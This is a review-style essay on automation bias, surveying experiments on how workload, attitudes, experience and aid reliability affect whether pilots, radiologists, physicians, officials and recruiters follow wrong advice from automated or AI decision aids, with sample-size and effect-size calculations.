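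Psychologists also disagree about what working memory tests measure. In a typical test, people memorise letters while checking sums, so a high score could reflect a large memory or an ability to resist distraction. In *The Relevance of Attention Control, Not Working Memory, in Human Factors*, Pak, McLaughlin and Engle (2023) argue that this makes the scores hard to interpret. They recommend studying attention control, the ability to direct one's thinking towards a goal. In *The role of attention control in complex real-world tasks*, Draheim, Pak and colleagues (2022) cite several studies in which attention control predicted behaviour better than working memory did.

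Workload may affect people differently because they differ in attention control. A pilot who is steering has to remember to look back at the gauges, which depends more on managing attention than on storing information. Researchers could test this by first measuring participants' attention control, then varying the number of tasks they perform with an aid that is sometimes wrong.

### Complacency potential and perceived workload

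Lawrence Prinzel and colleagues studied attitudes and workload together in an experiment published in 2005. *Research on Hazardous States of Awareness and Physiological Factors in Aerospace Operations* (Prinzel, 2002) appears to describe the same experiment. Forty students did the steering, fuel and gauge-monitoring tasks from the 1993 experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues. The automation that monitored the gauges had either constant or variable reliability. The researchers split the students at the median score on the 1993 complacency-potential questionnaire.

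| | Low complacency potential | High complacency potential |
|---|---|---|
| Rated workload (0 to 100) | 46.7 | 57.1 |
| Steering error | 16.0 | 30.2 |
| Boredom proneness (0 to 28) | 14.9 | 25.9 |

High scorers who had constant automation were worse at detecting the faults it missed. The other three groups performed about equally well. The effect of the automation's consistency therefore depended on attitude, which partly supports the theory that complacency potential affects behaviour only in certain conditions.

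However, the experiment did not test whether attitude moderates the effect of workload, because everyone had the same three tasks. High scorers found those tasks more demanding, rating their workload ten points higher, but extra tasks would not necessarily have harmed them more than low scorers.

The steering results also cast doubt on whether the high scorers were complacent. Someone who neglects the gauges because the computer is monitoring them should have more attention left for steering. But the high scorers made steering errors that were nearly twice as large, so they seem to have been struggling with the whole job.

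Other questionnaires in the study support the same conclusion. According to Gawron, complacency potential correlated 0.71 with a measure of everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs, and 0.60 with proneness to boredom. If scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.71 means that about three-quarters of people fall in the same half of the group on both questionnaires. A difference that the researchers attributed to attitudes could therefore be largely a difference in absent-mindedness. Prinzel combines the two explanations, proposing that people who have trouble dividing their attention resort to trusting the automation.

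Students whose automation varied in reliability also steered worse than those whose automation had constant reliability, with average errors of 28.9 and 17.2. Unlike the results of the 1993 experiments, this result suggests that closer monitoring may worsen performance on other tasks.

### Confident people who refuse help

Prinzel's self-efficacy experiment did vary workload. Its 30 participants were mostly pilots or trainee pilots, and the rest had a lot of experience with a computer flight simulator. They first did a monitoring test and rated how confident they were in their ability to do it. The more confident half and the less confident half performed equally well on the test, so confidence was not simply a sign of skill. Everyone later did the steering, fuel and gauge tasks at two levels of difficulty and could hand the steering to the computer.

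Under high workload, 87 per cent of the less confident group handed over the steering, and nobody in the confident group did. Lee and Moray's theory would predict this if both groups trusted the automation about equally. But Prinzel doesn't report how many people handed over the steering under low workload, so these figures do not establish that workload affected the two groups differently.

The confident group monitored the gauges better overall, scoring 0.89 on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect), compared with 0.74 for the less confident group. The less confident group did badly mainly when the automation's reliability was constant. Prinzel also writes that the less confident group did better than the confident group under high workload, because handing over the steering had freed their attention. But in his results section he doesn't give monitoring scores for each level of workload,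 and he sometimes confuses workload with reliability.

Handing over the steering may have been the best way to cope, and it is not automation bias in itself. The confident people rated the work as more demanding, perhaps because they insisted on doing all of it themselves. The hospital equivalent might be a senior doctor who ignores a useful aid on a busy night.

### Comparing people with themselves

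Someone who feels busier than their colleagues may have more to do, less skill or a habit of giving high ratings. Comparing people can't easily separate these explanations, but measuring the same person repeatedly removes the effect of differences between people that stay constant.

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) used this approach with 204 students who managed simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. For half the students, the automation highlighted conflicts, in which aircraft might come too close to each other. For the others, it moved the aircraft apart itself. The automation missed six of the 30 conflicts, and the students had to find those themselves. Every three minutes, they rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10.

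When a student's workload was one point above their own average, the odds that they would resolve a conflict the automation had missed fell by a factor of 1.75. For someone who usually resolves 70 per cent of these conflicts, the rate would fall to about 57 per cent. Students with a higher average workload did not do significantly worse when the researchers analysed everyone together. A study that took only one rating from each student could therefore have missed the relationship.

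Griffiths and colleagues also tested whether a rise in workload harmed people more if their workload was usually high, and found no significant interaction. This is the most direct test here of whether workload affects some people more than others, but it grouped people by their usual workload, not by attitude, working memory or cognitive style. Each student also had only six chances to catch a missed conflict.

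The experiment cannot show that workload increased automation bias, because no group did the main sessions without automation. Workload was also self-reported, and the team's earlier experiment, with 102 people, found no effect of workload. Contrary to what many would expect, students were better at catching the automation's misses when they trusted it more than they usually did, perhaps because they had learned what it could and couldn't do.

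About 37 per cent of the variation in whether students caught the misses was between individuals, and 63 per cent was within them. For checking time in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, the share between individuals was 23 per cent. Some people are evidently more careful than others, but the same person's behaviour varies a lot from one case to the next. Neither percentage shows which traits are responsible for the differences between people.

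### How many people an experiment needs

None of these experiments was large enough to detect a modest interaction between a personal trait and workload. For example, if heavy workload raised the rate of commission errors from 20 to 30 per cent among people enthusiastic about automation, and from 20 to 25 per cent among sceptics, the interaction would be the difference between the two rises, or 5 percentage points.

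An experiment to detect it needs four groups, or cells: enthusiasts and sceptics, each under low and high workload. Suppose each person makes one decision after wrong advice. The number of people needed in each cell is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (sum of p(1 − p) over the four cells) ÷ (interaction)²

Here p is the error rate in a cell. The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and the 0.84 is for 80 per cent power. The term p(1 − p) measures how much chance affects each person's result. For error rates of 20, 30, 20 and 25 per cent, the four terms are 0.16, 0.21, 0.16 and 0.1875, which add up to 0.7175. The calculation is then

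n = 7.84 × 0.7175 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 2,250

That is about 9,000 people in total. Detecting the average effect of workload, a rise of 7.5 points, would take only about 1,000.

Asking each person to make several decisions helps, but by how much depends on the design. Decisions by the same person tend to be alike, so ten decisions from one person are less informative than one decision from each of ten people. If r is the correlation between two decisions by the same person, and each person makes m decisions at only one level of workload, the required number of people is multiplied by

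(1 + (m − 1) × r) ÷ m

If everyone instead works at both levels and makes m decisions at each, the multiplier is about (1 − r) ÷ m, and each person also counts in two cells. A generally careless person makes more errors at both levels, so comparing the levels within each person removes most of that carelessness from the result. The table uses the prescribing study's figure for checking time, r = 0.23, but the correlation for errors could be different.

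| Design | Decisions after wrong advice, per person | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| One workload level | 1 | 9,000 |
| One workload level | 10 | 2,760 |
| Both workload levels | 1 at each | 3,470 |
| Both workload levels | 10 at each | 350 |

If each person were tested at only one level of workload, the experiment would need at least about 2,070 people, however many decisions each person made. Testing everyone at both levels would require far fewer, though the estimate of 350 is optimistic because it assumes that workload affects all enthusiasts equally and all sceptics equally. If the effect varied within each group with a standard deviation of 10 points, the experiment would need about 470 people.

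Repetition can also change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. An aid that is right 70 per cent of the time has to advise on about 67 cases to give each person 20 pieces of wrong advice, and one that is right 95 per cent of the time has to advise on 400. People may become tired, or learn from the aid's errors that they need to watch it. Those who start under time pressure may keep hurrying after it ends, as they did in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment.

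These totals cover only errors after wrong advice. Separating automation bias from ordinary mistakes also requires groups without the aid, which doubles the number of cells to eight. If unaided people made the error 5 per cent of the time in every condition, an experiment with one decision per person would need nearly 23,000 people.

The answer may also depend on how researchers compare the increases. Enthusiasts and sceptics will often have different error rates even when they are not busy. If workload raises one group's rate from 20 to 30 per cent and the other's from 10 to 15, the first group's increase is twice as large in percentage points, but both rates have risen by half. A hospital that wants to prevent as many errors as possible should compare the percentage points, and would prevent more errors by reducing the first group's workload.

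## Experiments with clinicians and other professionals

Most participants in the experiments on workload and thinking style were students or paid online workers. Professionals know more about the tasks they use decision aids for, so they may be harder to mislead. But they may also have used a good aid for years and stopped expecting it to fail. Most experiments with professionals have tested doctors, often with medical images, though some have tested pilots, civil servants and recruiters. These experiments leave little doubt that wrong advice can mislead trained people, but they provide far less evidence about whether it misleads them more when they are busy or when they have a particular thinking style.

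### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for reporting how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

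| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the system suggested too high a category, inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely to follow it than radiologists in either of the other groups. The 11 inexperienced radiologists had been reading mammograms for an average of five months, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging.

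These figures compare bad advice with good advice, not with no advice, because the radiologists always had a suggestion. The 60-point drop among inexperienced radiologists therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the loss of help from right ones. A simple model gives a rough idea of each. Suppose radiologists adopt the suggestion in a fixed share of cases, f, whether it is right or wrong, and otherwise use their own judgement, which is right in a share u of cases. Then

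accuracy with right suggestions = f + (1 − f) × u

accuracy with wrong suggestions = (1 − f) × u

Subtracting the second from the first gives f. For the inexperienced group, f is about 0.60 and u is 0.198 ÷ 0.401, or 0.49. For the very experienced group, f is about 0.37 and u is 0.72.

By these estimates, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by about 30 percentage points among the inexperienced radiologists (from 49 to 20 per cent) and by about 26 among the very experienced ones (from 72 to 46 per cent). The losses are similar because the inexperienced group followed the system more often but would have got fewer cases right without it. Right suggestions raised accuracy by about 30 points in the inexperienced group and about 10 in the very experienced group. The model is surely too simple, since experienced radiologists ought to be better at recognising a bad suggestion. But it shows that the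 big gap in accuracy between the two groups under wrong advice could reflect skill at reading mammograms as well as resistance to the aid.

The model also assumes that the images with wrong suggestions were no harder than the others. *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which difficulty mattered a great deal. Some physicians received a computer-generated list of possible diagnoses for each written case, and others did not. The list omitted the right diagnosis in half the cases.

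| Cases | Correct diagnoses with the list | Correct diagnoses without it |
|---|---|---|
| List included the right diagnosis | 84.1% | 72.7% |
| List left it out | 30.7% | 38.6% |

On the cases where the list was bad, physicians with lists scored 30.7 per cent and physicians without them scored 38.6 per cent. The difference, about 8 percentage points, is the fair estimate of the harm from a bad list, and it was not statistically significant. A rough 95 per cent interval, treating the judgements as independent, runs from 22 points of harm to 6 points of benefit. Physicians with lists did 53 points worse on these cases than on the other cases, but most of that gap came from the cases themselves, because physicians without lists also did 34 points worse on them.

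Dratsch and colleagues made up their system's suggestions, so its errors did not necessarily fall on hard images, where a real system's errors often occur. Sánchez (2026) adds in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that the system erred far more often than systems in clinical use and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect would be in routine screening.

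### The same radiologists with and without an aid

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) made a more informative comparison in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in the arteries of the brain) on 20 scans. They read each scan once with commercial AI software and once without it, at least four weeks apart. In each session they used the software for only one of two sets of scans, so practice should not have favoured either condition. On ten of the scans, the software marked at least one normal blood vessel as an aneurysm.

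The three least experienced radiologists had worked in neuroradiology for a year or less. They rated the falsely marked places as certainly free of an aneurysm in 19 of 30 judgements without the software and in 7 of 30 with it. For three board-certified radiologists, the number fell from 18 to 14, which could easily be chance, and for three specialists in neuroradiology it stayed at 19.

The inexperienced radiologists also gained the most from the software. They found 69 per cent of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Their specificity, the share of patients without an aneurysm whom they correctly cleared, fell from 81 to 66 per cent, though this drop was not statistically significant. There were only three people at each level of experience, so one unusually trusting resident could account for much of the difference between levels.

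Some of the apparent bias may have been caution. The inexperienced radiologists recommended a follow-up MRI scan for the falsely marked places 21 times with the software and nine times without it. Missing an aneurysm can be fatal, whereas an MRI scan is mostly an inconvenience. Two of the nine radiologists said that, because of the legal risk, they would feel obliged to follow up whatever the software marked, even if they doubted it.

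These were commission errors. For omission errors, Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service, who examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without the prompts to 39 per cent with them. The drop is much larger than the 12 points that Alberdi and colleagues found with older software, though the eye-tracking researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. The readers' eye movements changed only when the prompts were wrong, which fits the theory that people make omission errors because the aid affects where they look.

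### Physicians consulting ChatGPT

A language model gives a doctor a diagnosis and an argument for it, rather than a mark on a scan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of such advice, run in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on using language models and evaluating their output. They were free to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half got the model's own recommendations, and the other half got versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

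According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research, about 70 per cent of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT. Blinded reviewers scored the quality of the physicians' reasoning.

| | Unmodified advice | Advice with planted errors | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

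The second group received advice with planted errors on only three of its six cases. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted differences on the flawed cases were about 28 points for reasoning and 37 points for the first-choice diagnosis. The effect was presumably larger among physicians who read the bad advice, since some never looked at it.

Like the mammography experiment, this trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without advice. The difference between its groups therefore combines the harm from bad advice with any benefit from good advice. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which good advice hardly helped. Fifty physicians worked through difficult cases, and the median score was 76 per cent with access to GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. GPT-4 scored 92 per cent by itself, so the physicians with access must have missed or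 rejected a lot of good advice. If correct recommendations would have helped the physicians in Pakistan equally little, most of the difference between their groups was harm from bad advice. But Goh's physicians had to question the model themselves, which may have made its help harder to get.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with 72 physicians who had also had AI training. All of them could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's typical accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, averaged from the judgements of three different language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings may have made them think harder about doubtful advice. They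 may equally have replaced one shortcut with a better one, since a doctor can distrust a recommendation rated red without examining it.

### Experience and the benefit of assistance

Several of these results suggest that inexperienced doctors have the most to gain from an aid and are the easiest to mislead. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* partly fits this pattern, since lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased output removed much of the benefit. But *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance*, a review of studies of chest images, cites some studies in which less experienced physicians benefited most and others in which more experienced ones did.

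The largest experiment on this question found no reliable relationship. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed the judgements of 140 radiologists on 324 chest X-ray cases. The radiologists gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 findings, such as a fracture or fluid around the lungs, with and without an AI's predictions. Yu and colleagues measured how far these probabilities were from the reference answers.

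Averaged across all findings, the AI's effect on individual radiologists ranged from making them 1.3 points less accurate to 1.4 points more accurate, a meaningful spread given that their average errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who benefited, either separately or together. When Yu and colleagues used all three characteristics to divide the radiologists into those who should benefit more and those who should benefit less, the first group gained an average of 0.07 points and the second gained 0.09.

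Experience and the other characteristics could still matter somewhat, but they are poor guides to which radiologists should have the AI. On a rough calculation that treats the two experience groups as independent, the difference between them could be as large as about 0.45 points. If Yu and colleagues had been able to sort the radiologists perfectly by how much they benefited, the difference would have been 0.83.

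Skill was no better as a predictor of how much AI helped. When Yu and colleagues measured each radiologist's unaided error and the benefit of AI on the same cases, less accurate radiologists seemed to benefit significantly more. When the researchers used separate cases for the two measurements, the relationship was no longer significant. The first result came largely from regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. A radiologist who is normally off by 10 points but happens to be off by 30 on one X-ray will probably do better on a second attempt, whether or not an AI helps. Researchers who select people for their poor first answers can easily mistake this improvement for a benefit of the aid.

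The AI's accuracy mattered far more. When its prediction was within 20 points of the reference answer, radiologists' accuracy improved by an average of 0.7 points. When it was off by more than 80 points, their accuracy fell by 16.8 points. If the radiologists' own estimates in those cases had been about right, they moved roughly a fifth of the way towards the AI's prediction. That is considerably less weight than the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study gave their AI, although the two figures come from different kinds of case.

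Predictions that were too high harmed radiologists' accuracy more than predictions that were too low. Radiologists often even became more accurate after seeing a prediction that was moderately too low. This can happen when the radiologist's own estimate is too high. Suppose the reference answer is 40, the radiologist estimates 80, and the AI predicts 10. If the radiologist moves a fifth of the way towards the AI's prediction, the new estimate is 66, which is closer to the reference answer. Yu and colleagues warn against using these results to infer how the radiologists were thinking, because the AI's errors were related to other features of the cases.

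Yu and colleagues' findings can be reconciled with those of the mammography experiment. Dratsch and colleagues found that experience helped when advice was wrong, whereas Yu and colleagues measured the overall effect of advice that was mostly right. An experienced radiologist who resists suggestions will lose less from the bad ones but also gain less from the good ones, so experience could strongly affect reliance while hardly changing the overall benefit.

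### The engine-fire experiment

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a simulated engine fire that is often cited in writing on automation bias. An automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Seventy-five per cent of them did so despite contradictory cockpit readings, compared with 25 per cent of those using a traditional checklist.

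The original source is *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), which compares two electronic checklists with a paper one during an engine shutdown. The sample was probably twelve crews. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes what appears to be the same simulation, in which twelve crews from a major airline tested the three checklists at NASA. One electronic version marked completed items automatically, while the other required the crew to acknowledge each item.

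If the researchers divided twelve crews equally, only four used each checklist, and the percentages mean three crews out of four and one out of four. An exact test on those numbers gives a p-value of about 0.49. The experiment would then show that professional crews can make this mistake, but it would be very weak evidence that an automated checklist makes it three times as likely.

Automation may not have been the only cause. Mosier and colleagues also compared crews who worked from the checklist with crews who carried out the steps from memory. They concluded that working from memory and relying on the checklist for the state of the aircraft would both discourage crews from gathering information. Crews can apparently follow a well-practised routine instead of checking the instruments, much as they can rely on automation instead.

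According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Mosier and others reported in 1998 that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. In the mammography experiment, by contrast, experience seemed to help against wrong suggestions. The two results may not conflict, because a pilot who has flown for years with a reliable warning system has had longer to learn that the absence of a warning usually means nothing is wrong.

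### Algorithms compared with human advisers

Researchers in public administration often ask instead whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a person giving the same advice. Suppose officials follow 40 per cent of an algorithm's wrong recommendations and 40 per cent of a colleague's. By Goddard's measure they may show considerable automation bias, because they are giving up correct answers, even though they defer no more to the algorithm than to the colleague.

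Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people follow an algorithm more than a human expert in three experiments in the Netherlands, one with more than a thousand civil servants. None found that they did. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach describe another pattern in the research, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow negative advice when it was about a person from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. An official who checks an algorithm's advice might therefore correct some of its errors but leave those that match the official's own prejudices.

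The civil servants did not show selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran that experiment shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but an experiment with one group of officials at one time cannot separate the effect of the scandal from that of training or professional habit.

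Doctors also seem to respond to the content of advice more than to its source. *Do as AI say* reports an experiment in which radiologists and physicians from internal and emergency medicine received right or wrong diagnostic advice, labelled as coming from an AI or a human. The radiologists did about 40 per cent better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians did about 38 per cent better. The label did not significantly affect either group's accuracy. Wrong advice can therefore do serious harm even when doctors don't defer to machines more than to people.

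*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) cites two earlier studies in which recruitment professionals seemed to prefer recommendations from their colleagues to those from an AI. In its own experiment, which did not compare the two sources, 93 people chose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a screen that showed an AI's assessment of each applicant. For each job, the AI overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it had not recognised. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' profiles.

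Participants who opened more pages of detailed information chose more of the suitable applicants, with correlations of 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second. As in the prescribing experiment, this may be because careful people both check more and choose better. Warning participants about possible system errors led to more checking, but telling them that they were legally responsible for the decision did not.

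The sample limits what the experiment can show about professionals. Ninety per cent of the participants were full-time students, and only ten had any experience in human resources. Kupfer and colleagues also excluded four people who finished both tasks unusually quickly. This is a common way to remove careless participants, but in a study of automation bias it may also remove people who simply accepted the computer's ranking.

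Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach ran an online hiring experiment with 260 people. Participants could edit an algorithm's scores for job applicants, and some participants had an algorithm that discriminated against one group. About 60 per cent of them did not report noticing the bias when asked. Even so, participants with the biased algorithm changed more scores than those with the fair one, so some corrected individual mistakes without seeing the pattern behind them. People with more negative attitudes to the applicants' group were more likely to miss the bias. This individual difference matters for the outcome, but it concerns prejudice rather than how much someone enjoys thinking.

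### Comparing tasks, error rates and effects

The effects in these experiments range from nothing to very large, partly because the researchers measured them against different things.

| Study | Participants and task | Wrong advice | Compared with | Effect of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists rating mammograms | 12 of 40 images | Right advice | 37 to 60 points fewer correct ratings |
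| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 44 physicians diagnosing written cases | 3 of 6 cases | Unmodified advice | 14 points lower across all six cases |
| *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* | Physicians diagnosing written cases | Half of cases | No advice | 8 points fewer correct diagnoses, not significant |
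| Kim and colleagues | 9 radiologists looking for aneurysms | 10 of 20 scans | No advice | Large for inexperienced readers, none for specialists |
| Yu and colleagues | 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays | A real model's errors, few of them large | No advice | 17 points less accurate after the worst predictions |
| Mosier and colleagues | Probably 12 airline crews in an engine emergency | One emergency | Paper checklist | 75% against 25% erred |
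| Kupfer and colleagues | 93 people, mostly students, choosing applicants | 3 of 10 applicants | Neither right advice nor none | No estimate |

The difference in tasks may explain why specialists resisted the aneurysm software while very experienced radiologists often followed wrong BI-RADS suggestions. A specialist can quickly inspect the one blood vessel marked on a scan, but a BI-RADS category covers the whole image, so checking it means more or less repeating the assessment. Sánchez suggests a similar explanation for why AI has helped more with detecting things in images than with open-ended diagnosis. This explanation also fits Lyell and Coiera's proposal that automation bias depends on how hard the output is to verify. But the aneurysm study had only three specialists, and no experiment here varied only the difficulty of checking.

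An aid that is wrong in 30 or 50 per cent of cases gives researchers many errors to study, but few hospitals would buy it. Yu and colleagues' experiment used a working model, and its radiologists made about 176,000 judgements with predictions within 20 points of the reference answer and only 371 with predictions more than 80 points off.

The number of extra mistakes an aid causes depends on how often it is wrong and how much its wrong advice lowers accuracy. If wrong advice lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points, an aid that is wrong 30 per cent of the time causes about nine extra mistakes per 100 cases, and one that is wrong 2 per cent of the time causes 0.6. People may check a highly reliable aid less, as Bailey and Scerbo found with automated monitoring, but even if this doubled the drop in accuracy, the more reliable aid would cause only 1.2 extra mistakes per 100 cases.

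None of the experiments in the table was designed to vary workload, and none reports a measure of cognitive style. The physicians using ChatGPT had 75 minutes and the participants choosing job applicants had ten minutes per job, but these limits applied to everyone. Every crew also dealt with the same engine fire. Rosbach and colleagues' pathology study did vary the time available, which is unusual among experiments with clinicians in their own field. Kupfer and colleagues measured conscientiousness and interest in technology, but only to account for them in the analysis. Otherwise, the studies mostly describe individual differences by years of experience, a measure that combines skill, confidence and familiarity with aids.

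Jovchevski and colleagues argue that when people have an unreasonable amount to do, their errors may not be automation bias, because they had no real opportunity to check. They apply this argument to reports of military analysts who spent only seconds approving each target that an AI had proposed. An experiment that kept adding tasks would at some point measure whether people could check, rather than their tendency to skip checks. Researchers could find that point by testing whether people instructed to check everything can still do so at each level of workload.

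Cognitive style would be simpler to measure, since a questionnaire takes a few minutes, but most of these experiments had too few participants for a questionnaire to reveal much. To be statistically significant, the correlation between questionnaire scores and errors would have to reach about 0.67 with nine radiologists, 0.38 with 27 and 0.17 with 140. Yu and colleagues recommend that future research consider radiologists' cognitive abilities, adaptability to new technology and decision-making processes, since the characteristics they measured explained so little.

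## From experiments to professional practice

Guidance for professionals already uses findings from other settings. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for sonographers, bases its warning about automation bias on experiments with mammograms, chest X-rays and pathology slides. It acknowledges that nobody has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong suggestions during a live scan.

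The warning is reasonable, since wrong advice has misled trained people in several fields and sonographers are unlikely to be immune. It is much harder to say how often wrong advice would mislead them. The size of an effect found in an experiment carries over to a workplace only if the two are similar in the factors that influence it, such as workload, the aid's error rate, the consequences of a mistake, users' expertise, and whether users find out about their errors.

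### When the aid is seldom wrong

In Goddard's experiment, general practitioners switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 17.3 per cent of the cases where the aid gave wrong advice. The aid was wrong in 30 per cent of cases, so these switches happened in 5.2 per cent of all cases (0.30 × 17.3). If they switched at the same rate, an aid that was wrong in 5 per cent of cases would cause switches in only about 0.9 per cent of all cases.

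| Share of advice that is wrong | Switches, if 17.3% of wrong advice causes one | Switches, if GPs followed all wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.2% of cases | 15.1% of cases |
| 5% | 0.9% of cases | 2.5% of cases |
| 1% | 0.2% of cases | 0.5% of cases |

The last column shows the largest percentage of cases in which wrong advice could have led the GPs to abandon a correct answer. They were right at first in only about half of the cases, so at most half of the wrong advice could have had this effect. Even if they had followed every mistake of the aid with a 5 per cent error rate, they would have lost fewer correct answers than they did in the experiment. The maximum would be higher for doctors who are usually right at first. If they were right in 90 per cent of cases, it would be 4.5 per cent for the same aid.

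The 17.3 per cent figure would probably change, however. People may check a more reliable aid less, and they also have good reason to defer to it more. Suppose a doctor and an aid disagree, exactly one of them is right, and their errors are independent. If the doctor is right half the time and the aid 70 per cent of the time, the doctor will be right in 30 per cent of these disagreements. If the aid is right 95 per cent of the time, the doctor will be right in only 5 per cent. A sensible doctor would therefore defer to the better aid more often, and so would follow a larger share of its few mistakes.

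*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) makes a similar point about judges who use algorithms. Their responsiveness may depend on how often they see recommendations, how many of these call for action, and how many are wrong. A trial that fixes all three may poorly predict what happens when a court uses the algorithm differently.

Experiments only partly support the idea that people are more likely to follow an aid's errors when those errors are rare. Merritt and colleagues cite several studies in which complacency was more likely with highly reliable systems. Skitka's students followed most of the wrong instructions from an aid that was seldom wrong. But when Manzey and colleagues varied how long an aid worked before its first wrong diagnosis, six of 22 students followed that diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20.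 The groups were too small to show that a longer run of correct diagnoses protects people, but there was no sign that it made them more careless.

*Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises other research in which people relied more on aids that were more reliable, but the increase in reliance was smaller than the improvement justified. None of this research measured negative consultations, so we can only guess how far the 17.3 per cent would rise.

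Rare errors may also be harder to notice. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled data missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one version, they missed more than half when targets made up 10 per cent of the items. Combining several people's judgements usually reduced errors, but not these misses, because a majority vote does not help when each person is more likely than not to miss the target. If an aid's mistakes are like other rare targets, asking a second person to check the same output might add less protection than managers expect.

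The rate also varies between tasks. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, the AI misled people in 1.7 per cent of the cases in which they were right at first. The equivalent figure for Goddard's GPs was 10.3 per cent. The people, questions and aids all differed, so the comparison can't explain the gap, but a hospital should not treat either figure as a constant.

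### Caseload and the acceptance of advice

*Radiologist burnout* defines a radiologist's workload as the number, size and complexity of examinations in a given time, and notes that urgent cases also interrupt the work. A countdown in an experiment limits only the time for one judgement. Adding a second task, such as one done with a joystick, is closer to a radiologist's workload, but a student can neglect that task for a few minutes without harming anyone, while a doctor's other tasks mostly involve patients who still need to be seen.

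Records from real workplaces would be better evidence, but there seems to be no field study from 2025 or 2026 that links caseload or shift length to acceptance of AI advice. *Impact of Physician Patient Load on Imaging Use in the Emergency Department* (Martini, Monas and Hodgson, 2026) compared physicians' workload with whether they ordered a scan, using six years of visits to one American hospital. The study did not involve AI advice. It measured workload by each patient's place in the physician's sequence for the day, from first to seventeenth. This measure combines caseload with tiredness, because a physician usually sees the tenth patient later in the shift than the second.

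An older study tested workload directly, though with simpler alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, used the records of 112 primary-care clinicians to find out why clinicians override so many alerts. How many alerts they accepted was related to the number of alerts they received, but not to the amount of work they had, such as the number of patients. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30 per cent for each additional reminder in the same visit, and also fell when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient.

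Further evidence suggests that overloaded clinicians dismiss alerts instead of obeying them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that nurses in British hospitals who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them, and reported being less vigilant, than nurses who received fewer than 10. Nurses with more alerts may have had sicker patients, and some of the data were self-reported. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff linked alert fatigue to time pressure and too much information, and said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose.

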